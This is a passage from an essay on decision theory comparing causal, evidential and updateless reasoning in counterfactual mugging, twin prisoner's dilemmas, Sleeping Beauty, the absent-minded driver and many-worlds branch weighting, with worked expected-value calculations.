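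For a causal reasoner to pay, the copy's answer must also affect the prediction. Suppose Omega deduces the agent's answer, but after heads an unrelated friend runs a copy of the agent and gives it the experience of hearing the request. The agent again has a credence of 0.5 in being a copy, but the copy's answer has no effect on the prize. Even if it cares about the original, a causal reasoner values paying at −0.5 × $100 = −$50 and refuses. An EDT agent pays, because the friend's copy restores its doubt about the coin, which is all that EDT was missing. Its own payment is evidence that Omega predicted payment, so it values paying at $4,950.

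### Computations that are never run

A causal reasoner could try to extend the argument to an Omega that only deduces the reasoner's answer. Perhaps the reasoner should allow that it is the computation Omega is reasoning about, even though Omega never runs that computation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest a moderate form of this. Whether an agent should identify with something might depend only on how that thing functions or behaves. If the agent believes a prediction will exactly match its action, it could treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself and consider that it might be an entity in the predictor's mind. An agent that gives this possibility a credence of 0.5 pays Omega for the same reason as before. Cooper and colleagues also find conditions under which a causal reasoner can justify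 the best policy by adjusting its self-locating beliefs in this way.

The suggestion preserves the causal part of the argument, because a prediction is a real event that leads Omega to pay out. It is harder to explain why the agent should doubt that it is the one standing in front of Omega. An agent thinking about whether to pay seems to know that something is running it, but a finished prediction does no thinking and may be only the word "pay" in Omega's records.

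An agent's experience can be evidence that it is being run, even though an unrun computation, if someone ran it, would also conclude that it was conscious and therefore existed. Unless the universe is large enough to contain every possible mind, most of the computations that would produce a human mind are never run. An agent that could not use its own experience as evidence would therefore have to conclude that it almost certainly did not exist.

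Some defenders of UDT have tried to avoid this conclusion. They suppose that every such computation follows the policy of concluding that it exists. The computations that would be wrong never run, so nobody ever holds the false belief. A mistake by an unrun computation is usually harmless, because nothing depends on its output. In the mugging, however, the original's $10,000 does depend on it. After heads, Omega pays according to what the agent's algorithm would return for the input "tails", even if Omega never runs the algorithm on that input, so acting on the mistake costs the original $10,000.

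This reasoning led to the change of mind about the case in which Omega would have made the sky green. Someone who accepts it can still believe that they exist and that the coin landed tails, while choosing as though the other outcome mattered. That amounts to adopting UDT. The reasoning gives little help to a causal reasoner, because an algorithm that never runs performs no act and so causes nothing. Omega's deduction depends mathematically rather than causally on what the algorithm would return.

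### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith doubts that uncertainty about who one is can rescue CDT, even when that uncertainty leads a causal reasoner to the better choice. Besides citing selfish agents and predictors that run no simulation, he relies on a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The authorities make a perfect copy of a deterministic program, put the two far apart, and give them identical inputs. Each can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Since they must choose alike, both get $1 million if they send the money and $1,000 if they do not.

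A causal reasoner takes the $1,000 even if it doesn't know which twin it is, because taking the money gives it $1,000 more whatever the other twin does. Carlsmith finds this choice "totally crazy". He thinks that as long as their choices remain closely enough linked, the twins should cooperate even if they have different hats, or even different goals, and so each knows which one it is. In that case, the argument for cooperating doesn't depend on uncertainty about one's identity.

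Neal defends defection in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between people who are only similar, such as two embezzlers from the same population. Neither embezzler's choice is a prediction of what the other in particular will do. His defense is weaker against Carlsmith's twins, who match each other at least as closely as any simulation matches its original. A committed causal reasoner can still insist that neither twin causes the other's choice, and accept that both will end up with $1,000.

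Carlsmith also reports that a different thought experiment, not the simulation argument, persuades him to take one box. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money, trying every trick he can think of, and finding each time that the closed box is full when he takes it alone and empty when he takes both. After enough rounds he would feel that he could decide what it contained, whether or not the predictor used a simulation. He concedes that such tricks would defeat any predictor without a very detailed model of him, so his example works best with the kind of predictor that Neal has in mind.

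An intuition about practice rounds won't convince someone who rejects it. The twin prisoner's dilemma is a more serious problem for defending CDT by adding beliefs about simulations, because an agent can have all the right beliefs about where its copies are and still defect. In counterfactual mugging, adding these beliefs gives a causal reasoner a good reason to pay some versions of Omega, but no general reason to follow the best policy.

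### What UDT needs instead

An agent following UDT pays if the prediction depends on its policy and it values the prize after heads. It pays even when it is certain that it is the original and that the coin landed tails, so Omega never needs to deceive anyone.

| What Omega does after heads | Causal reasoner that would care about the original | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a copy, tells it "tails" and rewards its answer | Pays | Pays |
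| Runs a copy, tells it "heads" and rewards its answer | Refuses after tails | Refuses after tails |
| Deduces what the agent would do after hearing "tails" | Refuses | Pays |
| Guesses at random | Refuses | Refuses |

The second row shows that UDT does not favor paying for its own sake. If Omega rewards the answer of a copy that is told "heads", the best policy is to agree on hearing "heads" and refuse on hearing "tails". This policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than agreeing in both cases.

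A causal reasoner has to decide which things in the world are copies of it, and there may be no clear answer for a rough simulation, an encrypted one or a deduction about what the agent will do. A UDT agent instead considers what Omega would have predicted if the agent's algorithm had returned something else. This can also be hard to settle. If Omega predicts from bowling scores, the scores would presumably have been the same whatever the algorithm returned, so on this reading a UDT agent refuses to pay even if such forecasts are usually right. An updateless EDT agent would pay, because its policy is evidence about its score. UDT therefore avoids having to identify copies, but it needs a general account of how predictions depend on what an algorithm returns, and it still lacks one.

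## When the predictor runs two copies

With one copy, an agent that hears the request can assign a credence of 0.5 each to heads and tails. If Omega runs two copies after heads, the agent must decide whether the extra copy should raise its credence in heads, and whether each copy can treat the whole prize as the result of its own choice.

In an online discussion of one of Yudkowsky's 2009 posts, a reader proposed a case that turns on these questions. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $101. If it lands heads, Omega runs two copies of the agent, tells each that the coin landed tails, and asks each for $101. It gives the original $100 if it predicts payment. Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

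0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50,

so the agent should plan to refuse. An agent following UDT does refuse, because the number of copies does not appear in its calculation. The reader was replying to someone who had defended paying Omega on the grounds that the agent might be a simulation, with a credence proportional to the number of simulations. The calculations below assume, as that defence does, that the copies care about the original's money.

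### Counting copies and counting prizes

The agent's credence in being a copy depends on how it answers the disputed Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga presented in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin to decide whether to wake her once or twice. After each waking, a drug makes her forget it. When she wakes, she must say how likely it is that the coin called for two wakings. Halfers say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Thirders say 2/3, because two of the three wakings she might be experiencing occur when the coin calls for two.

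In the two-copy mugging, an agent that uses thirding has a credence of 2/3 that it is one of the copies and 1/3 that it is the original after tails. An agent that uses halfing keeps its credence in heads at 1/2 and splits it evenly between the copies, giving each 1/4.

An EDT agent treats its own payment as evidence that every instance pays. With thirding, it values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33, so it pays. With halfing, it values paying at −$0.50, so it refuses, which matches the best plan.

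The $33 comes from counting each prize twice. Suppose an agent that always pays plays 300 games, and the coin lands heads in 150 of them. The agent pays $15,150 and receives $15,000, losing $150. But its instances hear the request 450 times, and 300 of those requests go to copies after heads. Counting a $100 gain for each of those 300 gives $30,000 in prizes, twice what Omega paid, and an average gain of $33 per request.

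Thirding gets the frequencies right, since two-thirds of the requests follow heads. The error is to assume as well that each copy's payment brings in the whole $100. The person who had defended the simulation argument made a similar point in reply. Two copies cannot each have the power to make Omega pay, so the agent has to agree twice in simulation for the original to receive the money once. If each copy claims only half the prize, paying is worth 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33.

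An EDT agent that uses thirding could defend the $33 by arguing, as DiGiovanni does about the original mugging, that an agent should choose by its present evidence and need not follow the plan that was best beforehand. This position is consistent, but the agent will lose money over a long series of games, a loss it could have prevented by refusing every time.

### How Omega uses the copies' answers

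A causal reasoner considers what its own answer would change if the other instances' answers stayed the same. It therefore needs to know how Omega combines the two copies' answers into one prediction, even though the copies would normally agree.

Suppose Omega picks one copy at random and uses its answer. Each copy then has a 50% chance of deciding whether the original gets $100. A causal reasoner who uses thirding values paying at 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33 and refuses.

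Now suppose Omega predicts payment only if both copies agree to pay. If s is the probability that the other copy would agree, paying is worth

2/3 × s × $100 − 1/3 × $101,

which is positive when s is above 0.505. A causal reasoner that expects the other copy to pay should pay, and one that expects it to refuse should refuse. Because the copies reason alike, either expectation will turn out to be correct. A policy is called ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere has no causal reason to depart from it, and here both paying and refusing are ratifiable.

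| Value of paying compared with refusing | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | +$33.00 | −$0.50 |
| CDT, Omega consults one copy at random | −$0.33 | −$25.50 |
| CDT, both must agree, agent expects the other copy to pay | +$33.00 | −$0.50 |
| CDT, both must agree, agent expects the other copy to refuse | −$33.67 | −$50.50 |

CDT with halfing refuses in every row, but it would also refuse some good bets. Suppose Omega consults one copy at random and the prize is $150. A policy of paying is now worth $24.50 before the toss. CDT with thirding values paying at 2/3 × $75 − 1/3 × $101 = $16.33 and pays. CDT with halfing values it at 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $101 = −$13 and refuses. It divides the prize between the copies twice, because each copy gets half the credence in heads and then half the influence over the prize.

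Omega could also award the original $100 prize if at least one copy agrees to pay. An agent can then profit by randomising, provided that its instances randomise independently. If each instance pays with probability p, at least one copy agrees with probability 2p − p², so the policy is worth

$50 × (2p − p²) − $50.50 × p.

The expected payoff is highest at p = 0.495, at about $12.25. The copies have two chances to win the prize, while the original has one chance to lose $101. CDT with thirding leads to the same policy. Paying is better if the other copy pays with a probability below 0.495, and refusing is better if that probability is higher, so only p = 0.495 is ratifiable.

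Neal finds a similar effect in Newcomb's problem. A predictor with imperfect simulations might run three and predict the majority choice. If every instance takes one box with probability p, the original does best when p is about 0.99983, which earns it eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but Neal takes it to refute the idea that the agent and its simulations are one person who must always make the same choice.

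The agent can reach this result from its own point of view. It has a credence of 1/4 that it is the original, and a simulation's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better by 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000, which is zero at the same value of p. However, always taking both boxes is ratifiable too. An agent that expects every other instance to take both boxes can't change the majority, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

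### The absent-minded driver

Double counting also explains an older puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, which Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, works through with numbers. A driver gets home by taking the second exit from a highway, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If she misses both, she spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second she won't remember having passed the first. If she drives on with probability b at each exit, her plan is worth

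4b(1 − b) + b² = 4b − 3b²,

which is highest at b = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

When she reaches an exit, she may be at either one. An EDT driver who uses thirding then values the policy at 2(4b − 3b²)/(1 + b). She prefers b of about 0.53 and expects about 1.67, although the same policy was worth only about 1.28 before the trip. Every trip that ends at home or at the motel passes both exits, so she counts its payoff twice. If she uses halfing, the value is 4b − 3b² again and she keeps to her plan. Schwarz concludes that the puzzle is a problem only for thirders.

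But a causal driver who uses thirding can also keep to the plan. If she expects to drive on with probability c at any other exit, the expected gain from driving on now instead of exiting is (4 − 6c)/(1 + c), which is zero only when c is 2/3. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended this solution in 1997. Schwarz objects that once she expects c to be 2/3, every probability of driving on now looks equally good to her, and she values her plan at 8/5 when it is worth 4/3. The objection is fair, because ratifiability identifies a stable policy but doesn't measure how good it is or rank it against the others.

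### When there really are two payoffs

Counting a payoff twice is correct if the agent receives it twice. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) imagines offering Sleeping Beauty, each time she wakes, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin called for two wakings. If she buys at price x, she gains 2 × (1 − x) over two wakings or loses x over one, so if she wants to maximize her total money, she should plan to buy at any price below £2/3. The highest price she would accept on waking depends on her decision theory and her self-locating beliefs.

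| Highest acceptable price | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | £0.80 | £0.67 |
| CDT | £0.67 | £0.50 |

As in the mugging, EDT with thirding is too eager and CDT with halfing is too cautious. Armstrong notes that EDT with halfing generally makes the same decisions as CDT with thirding, so one cannot infer an agent's self-locating beliefs from its bets alone. A Beauty who cares about her average gain per waking would buy only at prices below £0.50, which makes the inference even harder.

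Armstrong proposes leaving self-locating probabilities out of the decision. In his anthropic decision theory, an agent looks for a "self-confirming linking", a claim about how several agents' decisions are related that comes true if they all believe it. For example, the claim might be that all the copies will decide alike. The agent accepts the linking if the others would too, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. In the two-copy mugging, the ordinary probability of heads is 0.5 and all instances answer alike, so the agent values paying at −$0.50 and refuses.

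Armstrong describes this as a version of UDT for problems about copies. He claims only that following it secures certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. This version also requires the agent to be clear about how much it values its copies' gains, a question that talk of probabilities can hide.

*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz 2025) also uses bets to test self-locating beliefs, but rejects the usual assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. If she instead follows a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, some series of bets would guarantee her a loss over time if she is a halfer, but none would if she is a thirder. Schwarz's argument supports the opposite conclusion, but his driver maximises expected utility by EDT. Both results therefore depend on the rule the agent uses to choose its bets.

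### Bill's copies

The reader who proposed the two-copy mugging also came up with a friend named Bill, who has a copy of the agent. Bill's copy leads an EDT agent to pay, even though that copy cannot affect the prize.

The effect of Bill's copies is easier to see if Omega already runs one copy after heads and Bill adds more. With Nesov's original sums, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 no matter how many copies Bill adds. If he adds n copies, the value of paying under each of the four combinations is as follows.

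| | Value of paying | Effect of Bill's copies on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with thirding | [(n + 1) × $10,000 − $100] / (n + 2) | Can make a bad bet look good |
| EDT with halfing | $4,950 | None |
| CDT with thirding | ($10,000 − $100) / (n + 2) | None |
| CDT with halfing | $5,000 / (n + 1) − $50 | Can make a good bet look bad |

CDT with halfing refuses a very good bet once Bill adds 100 copies, because the agent then thinks it is unlikely to be the copy that matters. EDT with thirding makes the opposite mistake and accepts a losing bet. When the stakes are again $101 and $100 and Omega runs one copy, the agent values paying at −$0.50 and refuses. If Bill adds one copy of his own, the agent values paying at $33 and pays, so it loses money on average because of a simulation that has no effect on anyone's payoff.

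An agent that uses CDT with thirding makes the same choice whether or not Bill runs copies of it, because his copies reduce its probability of being the original and its probability of being Omega's copy by the same proportion. With EDT and halfing, the choice stays the same only if Omega also runs a copy. Otherwise, Bill's first copy changes the agent's choice from refusing to paying.

Bill's copy should make no difference by the *ex ante* standard. A defender of EDT can reply that the copy changes what the agent knows about the coin.

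The reader then offered a version without a copy. After heads, Bill holds any winnings for the agent and perfectly imitates Omega asking for money. If the agent pays, Bill returns the payment and hands over the winnings. If the agent refuses, there are no winnings, because Omega predicted the refusal. The person who hears the request is now real in both outcomes. An agent that pays has an even chance of leaving with $10,000, so paying looks sensible even for a selfish agent that doesn't care about copies. A causal reasoner still refuses if it believes that Bill would hand over any winnings whether or not it paid. EDT pays in both versions because the agent doesn't know how the coin landed, and Bill's copy was just one way to create that uncertainty.

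### What causal reasoning with thirding guarantees

In all these examples, CDT with thirding allows the best policy. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that this holds whenever all instances are exact copies that choose independently using the same policy. Cooper and colleagues restate the result and build on it.

Let U(p) be the value, before the toss, of paying with probability p. If the agent raises p slightly, U changes a little at each point where an instance decides. The contribution of each point is the expected number of times an instance reaches it, multiplied by the causal gain from paying there. Thirding sets the agent's credence in being at a point equal to the same expected number, divided by the expected total. The causal advantage of paying, averaged with thirding's credences, is therefore

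U′(p) / (expected number of decisions),

where U′(p) is the rate at which U changes with p. When Omega consults one copy at random, for example, U(p) is −$0.50 × p. An average of 1.5 instances hear the request, so the advantage is −$0.50/1.5 = −$0.33, as before.

If the best policy is a mixture, U′ is zero there, so the agent has no reason to prefer either act. If the best policy is always to pay or always to refuse, U′ gives the agent no reason to switch. The best policy is therefore ratifiable in both cases. With halfing, the credences do not match the expected numbers, so a causal reasoner may reject the best policy, as in the example with the $150 prize.

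However, CDT with thirding can also allow policies that are not the best. When both copies must agree, U(p) is $50 × p² − $50.50 × p. Always refusing, always paying, and paying with probability 0.505 are all ratifiable. Always refusing is the best policy, and paying with probability 0.505 is the worst, with an average loss of about $12.75. A causal reasoner that settles on the worst policy finds paying and refusing equally good, so it has no reason to change its policy.

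Choosing the best of the ratifiable policies may be difficult in larger problems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) reports that it is NP-complete to tell whether some strategy reaches a target value or every strategy falls short of it by a given margin, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The paper treats ratifiable strategies, which it calls CDT equilibria, as an easier target for optimisation algorithms.

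### Predictors that are not exact copies

Most predictors are not exact copies of the agent, so Cooper and colleagues ask when one can model a predictor as though it ran such copies. In their simplest example, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 75% of the time. Beforehand, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. One can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin to choose between simulating the agent and deciding at random whether to fill the closed box. The agent decides twice if the predictor runs a simulation and once if it doesn't, as in Sleeping Beauty.

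Thirding gives the agent a credence of 1/3 that it is the simulation, so a causal reasoner expects one-boxing to beat two-boxing by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Halfing gives a credence of 1/4 and a difference of $249,250. The agent takes one box either way, but the two rules can lead to different choices when the predictor is very weak. With thirding, a causal reasoner takes one box if the accuracy is above 0.5005, which is exactly when one-boxing is the better policy. With halfing, the accuracy must be above about 0.501.

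A prediction may depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues imagine a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin, Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

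Theodora could run three simulations of Dorothea each time, copy the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise do the opposite. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. CDT allows her to always defect, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36 or about 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is her best policy, and 0.36 is her worst.

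Such a model is possible only if F is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients, treating p and 1 − p as separate variables. Even some simple polynomials have no such model. Suppose that after heads Omega awards the prize with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of paying. An agent that always refuses gets nothing, so Omega must give nothing when all its simulations refuse. But an agent that pays half the time is certain to get the prize, and no finite number of simulations can guarantee that, because they might all refuse by chance.

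Cooper and colleagues therefore develop a more general method, which requires only that predictions depend smoothly on the agent's policy (F must be differentiable). The agent's credence in being a given predictor or twin is proportional to how often that one is expected to act, multiplied by a weight for how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. With these beliefs, CDT always allows the best policy. If F is continuous but not differentiable, one can approximate it with models that contain more and more simulations, and their best policies approach the best policy of the original problem.

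If F jumps, the method can fail, and Cooper and colleagues prove that the failure extends beyond their own proposal. They consider all rules for self-locating beliefs that give some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise. In at least one problem, none of these rules lets CDT choose the best policy.

The difficulty appears in a version of the mugging where Omega gives $10,000 after heads only if the agent's probability of paying is exactly one half. Paying half the time is the best policy whether the prize is $10,000 or $20,000. A causal reasoner will randomise only if paying and refusing seem equally good to it. Its beliefs about which instance it is are not allowed to depend on the size of the prize, so if the two options seem equally good at $10,000, they do not at $20,000. In the smooth version with 4p(1 − p), the best probability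 of paying shifts slightly with the prize, from 0.49875 to about 0.4994, and the agent's beliefs can shift too.

The method also requires the instances to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. An agent that can randomise independently of its simulation should pick a box at random, for an average profit of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If the two always make the same choice, any box the agent takes will be empty, so it should take neither. But a causal reasoner that might be the real agent will still want the box it thinks the simulation is less likely to take, since that box seems to offer a profit of at least $0.50. Changing its beliefs about which instance it is does not remove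 this incentive.

Even where the method works, it can require beliefs that are hard to accept. Cooper and colleagues point out that in a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours, CDT may miss the best policy if each twin considers only the possibilities that fit the shoes it sees. To find that policy, each twin must give some credence to being the one with the other shoes. The simulation argument was supposed to let a causal reasoner follow the best plan while updating fully on its own observations, but a twin with this credence has not fully updated.

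## When the coin is quantum and the other branch exists

Suppose Omega tosses a quantum coin, for example by measuring the spin of an electron, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. The coin then lands heads in one branch and tails in another. In the heads branch, a person with all the agent's memories from before the toss either receives $10,000 or goes without it, and that person exists even if Omega never runs a copy of the agent. This would undermine one argument for refusing to pay after tails, which is that the coin did not land heads, so nobody was ever going to receive the $10,000.

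### Branches and their weights

Before the measurement, the electron is in a superposition of two states, spin up and spin down, each with a number called its amplitude. In the textbook account, the measurement produces one of the two results at random, and the Born rule gives the probability of each as the squared size of its amplitude. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the random step, so that the deterministic equation that governs electrons also governs measuring devices and people. Mandolesi (2018) explains in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that the observer then enters a superposition too, with one version who has seen "up" and another who has seen "down". Each version belongs to a branch that develops almost exactly as if the other did not exist. The squared amplitude is now the branch's weight, and the weights of all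 branches add up to 1.

If every result occurs, it is unclear what the probability of a result could be. Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, separates the problem of how a measurement can be a matter of chance at all from the problem of why the chances should equal the weights. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued from decision theory that a rational agent who believed in many worlds would bet as though the weights were probabilities. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, derives this from a list of axioms.

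The proof starts from a symmetry between two bets on a measurement whose results have equal weight. One bet pays a prize on "up" and the other pays the same prize on "down". If someone then erased every record of which result won the prize, the two bets would leave the world in the same physical state. An agent that does not care about the records should therefore value the bets equally, which means counting the two branches equally. If the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, a further measurement can split the heavier branch into two branches of 1/3 each without changing what anyone receives. The heavier result then has two of the three equal branches, so it should count twice as much as the other.

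Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, keeps the arithmetic but interprets a branch's weight as a measure of how much a rational agent cares about that branch. Wallace had argued that someone facing a measurement should feel uncertain about what she will see. Greaves imagines Alice, who knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down", and thinks Alice has nothing to be uncertain about. But Alice still has to balance one successor's interests against the other's. If she signs a form, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. If chocolate is as much better than nothing as olives are worse, she should sign when "down" has the greater weight, because she then cares more about that successor.

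There is no definite number of branches, so an agent has no clear way to care about each one equally, even if that might seem fairer. Physics determines only roughly where one branch ends and another begins, and a slightly different division can greatly change how many branches contain a result while the result's total weight stays the same. But Greaves doubts that the proof forces anyone to care about branches in proportion to their weight, because it assumes that a rational agent is indifferent to how an experimenter carries out a given measurement. She is willing to accept caring by weight as a basic principle, arguing that people also have no deeper justification for caring about their own future selves and manage without one.

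### The many-worlds rule and Nesov's postscript

If Omega tosses a fair quantum coin, an agent following the many-worlds rule counts both branches by weight. Paying adds

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

to the total, so the agent pays. This is also what a policy of paying was worth before the toss, but here both terms describe something that happens. One person hands over $100, and another really receives the prize.

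The break-even weight of heads is 1/101, the same as the break-even probability for an ordinary coin. At that weight, the tails branch can be treated as 100 branches that each have the same weight as heads, so that one person gains $10,000 and a hundred people lose $100 each.

The many-worlds rule specifies which branches to count, but an agent will pay only if it also treats the prediction as depending on its choice. A causal reasoner does not, so it values paying at −$50 and refuses even if it cares about both branches. It would also refuse after an ordinary toss if it kept its prior. An EDT agent that cares about both branches pays. Seeing tails tells it only which branch it is in. The heads branch is still real, and paying is evidence that the person there has $10,000. An agent can therefore follow the many-worlds rule while updating on everything it learns.

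Nesov anticipated this reason for paying and added a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging* to remove it. He stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in "the overwhelming measure" (weight) of the many worlds, and he tells readers to ignore the small fraction that sees a different result. So in nearly all of reality, Omega asks for $100 and nobody gets a prize. If heads has a weight of 0.001, for example, paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90 under the many-worlds rule, so an agent that follows the rule refuses.

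A UDT agent still pays. Its prior gave equal probability to a coin that lands heads in almost every branch and a coin that lands tails in almost every branch, and it acts on that prior even after learning which coin it was.

| Omega's coin | Value of paying by the many-worlds rule | Value of paying by UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum; agent knew beforehand that heads has weight 0.5 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
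| Quantum; agent knew beforehand that heads has weight 0.001 | −$89.90 | −$89.90 |
| One side has weight 0.999; each side was equally likely to be that side, and it is tails | −$89.90 | $4,950 |
| Only one outcome is real; each was equally likely, and it is tails | −$100 | $4,950 |

The two rules agree when the agent knew the weights from the start, because its prior then matches them, but they disagree when it was originally uncertain about which branches exist. UDT gives the heads outcome half the total even if that outcome has almost no weight, or none, as when mathematics rules it out. Belief in many worlds therefore cannot explain why a UDT agent pays in Nesov's case.

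### When the agent is unsure about the physics or the coin

An agent that follows the many-worlds rule needs to know some physics. Suppose the coin is a fair quantum coin and the agent has a credence of r that many-worlds is true. If it is false, only the tails outcome exists and paying simply costs $100. Paying is therefore better when

r × $4,950 exceeds (1 − r) × $100,

which is true for any r above 2/101, or about 0.02. With r = 0.1, paying is worth $405, and with r = 0.01, it is worth −$49.50. An agent need not find many-worlds likely in order to pay on these grounds.

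Here r is the agent's credence after it sees tails. If weights play the role of chances when scientists test theories, as Greaves conjectures, then tails was equally expected on both theories, and r is the same as the agent's credence before it saw the result. In that case, seeing tails does not favour many-worlds, even though many-worlds guarantees that someone sees it.

The agent may also be unsure whether the coin is quantum. If it is certain of many-worlds and gives credence q to a fair quantum coin and the rest to a coin that lands tails everywhere, it should pay when q is above 2/101, the same threshold as for r. If it is unsure of both, and the two questions are independent, it should pay when q × r is above 2/101. Even an everyday coin might count as quantum. Wallace thinks that chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, are probably the main source of branching.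 If a vigorous toss is chaotic enough to give heads a weight of more than 1/101, a believer in many-worlds who follows the rule should pay.

A UDT agent whose prior gives heads an even chance can pay without deciding whether there is one world or many. Heads had a probability of 0.5 if there is one world and has an expected weight of 0.5 if there are many, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in either case.

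### The person who pays and the person who is paid

The many-worlds rule adds together money that goes to two different people. Before the toss, this looks like ordinary prudence. Wallace answers the objection that in a branching world the benefits of a bet go to future copies of the agent, not to the agent. He replies that people always act for the sake of a future self, and that a future self is one's own because of how it develops from one's present self. Both successors develop from the original agent in the right way. But Omega asks for the money after the toss. Greaves points out that Alice's two successors are each a continuation of the earlier Alice, but not of each other. An agent who has seen tails will therefore never be the one who receives the $10,000.

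In Wallace's account, the probability of a future result for an observer is the weight of the future branches that contain it, divided by the weight of the branch the observer is already in. The heads branch is not in the future of someone who has seen tails, and if this person pays, all of their successors are $100 poorer. Someone who cares about their successors by weight would therefore want, before the toss, to pay if it lands tails, but would refuse after seeing tails, just like an agent that updates after an ordinary coin. The many-worlds rule requires the agent to keep caring about a branch that is no longer part of its future. Neither Deutsch's argument nor Greaves's reading supports that requirement.

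One of Wallace's axioms, diachronic consistency, may seem to forbid this change of mind. Suppose an act splits the world, and each of the agent's successors can then choose between two further acts. If some successors prefer the first and none prefers the second, the original agent must prefer the plan on which they all perform the first. Wallace argues that anyone who accepts a conflict of interest with their successors no longer sees them as the same person. Because branching happens constantly, agents could not carry out any plans if such conflicts were common.

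However, the axiom only compares plans that start with the same act. If that act includes the toss, Omega's prediction and any prize it pays after heads, then all of these are fixed across the plans. The successor who sees tails prefers to refuse, and the successor who sees heads has nothing to choose. The axiom then requires the original agent to prefer refusing too, by 0.5 × $100 = $50, as the causal reasoner does. If the prediction instead varies with the plan, paying and refusing do not start with the same act, and the axiom does not apply.

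Wallace's reason for the axiom is more relevant to the mugging than the axiom itself. An agent that wants its successor to pay Omega has a conflict of interest with a successor who refuses. But this doesn't show whose preference should prevail, and Omega's unique offer doesn't threaten planning in general. Wallace accepts that isolated conflicts occur, as when someone asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine, although he says that people don't usually regard such conflicts as rational.

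Greaves quotes a more relevant principle from Wallace's 2002 paper, that an agent that has rationally chosen a strategy should keep to it unless it learns something relevant to that strategy. After an ordinary toss, the agent learns which outcome occurred. Before a quantum toss, it already knows that someone will see tails and hear Omega's request, and afterwards it learns only that it is that person. This information is irrelevant if the agent cares about both branches equally, so it should pay, but highly relevant if it cares only about its own future, in which case it may refuse.

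According to Mandolesi, diachronic consistency also requires that a choice in one branch ignore what exists in others, and Wallace does not defend this requirement. Mandolesi imagines a bet on a fair quantum coin that pays $1,000 on one side and costs $100 on the other. An agent who would normally accept the bet might decline it on learning that it has already won $1,000 in a parallel branch, because it thinks that more branches with $1,000 would not make up for a new branch with a loss. Mandolesi sees nothing in the physics that makes this unreasonable, unless one already assumes that weights matter. If he is right, someone who has seen tails may consider the heads branch when deciding whether to pay Omega. But in his example, knowing about a richer branch gives the agent a reason to turn down a good bet, so considering other branches does not always favour paying.

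### Price's objection

The philosopher Huw Price doubts that rational agents must add up weighted outcomes. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he argues that belief in many worlds changes what there is to care about. With an ordinary gamble, people can largely ignore a very unlikely victim because that victim will almost certainly never exist. If every outcome occurs, the victim certainly exists, and their pain is just as real even if the outcome has a low weight.

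Price imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to replace it in an operation that carries a small risk to his other leg, and he is happy to accept. He then learns that they will copy his whole body and take a leg from the copy, who will wake up without it. He finds this much less acceptable, and hearing that the copy will be in another branch with very low weight does not help.

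In his view, choosing in a many-worlds universe resembles distributing goods among a group of people. Someone might refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains to the others. Someone might also mind unequal good luck less than unequal bad luck, and gladly accept a trivial loss in most branches so that one successor is certain to receive a very large gain.

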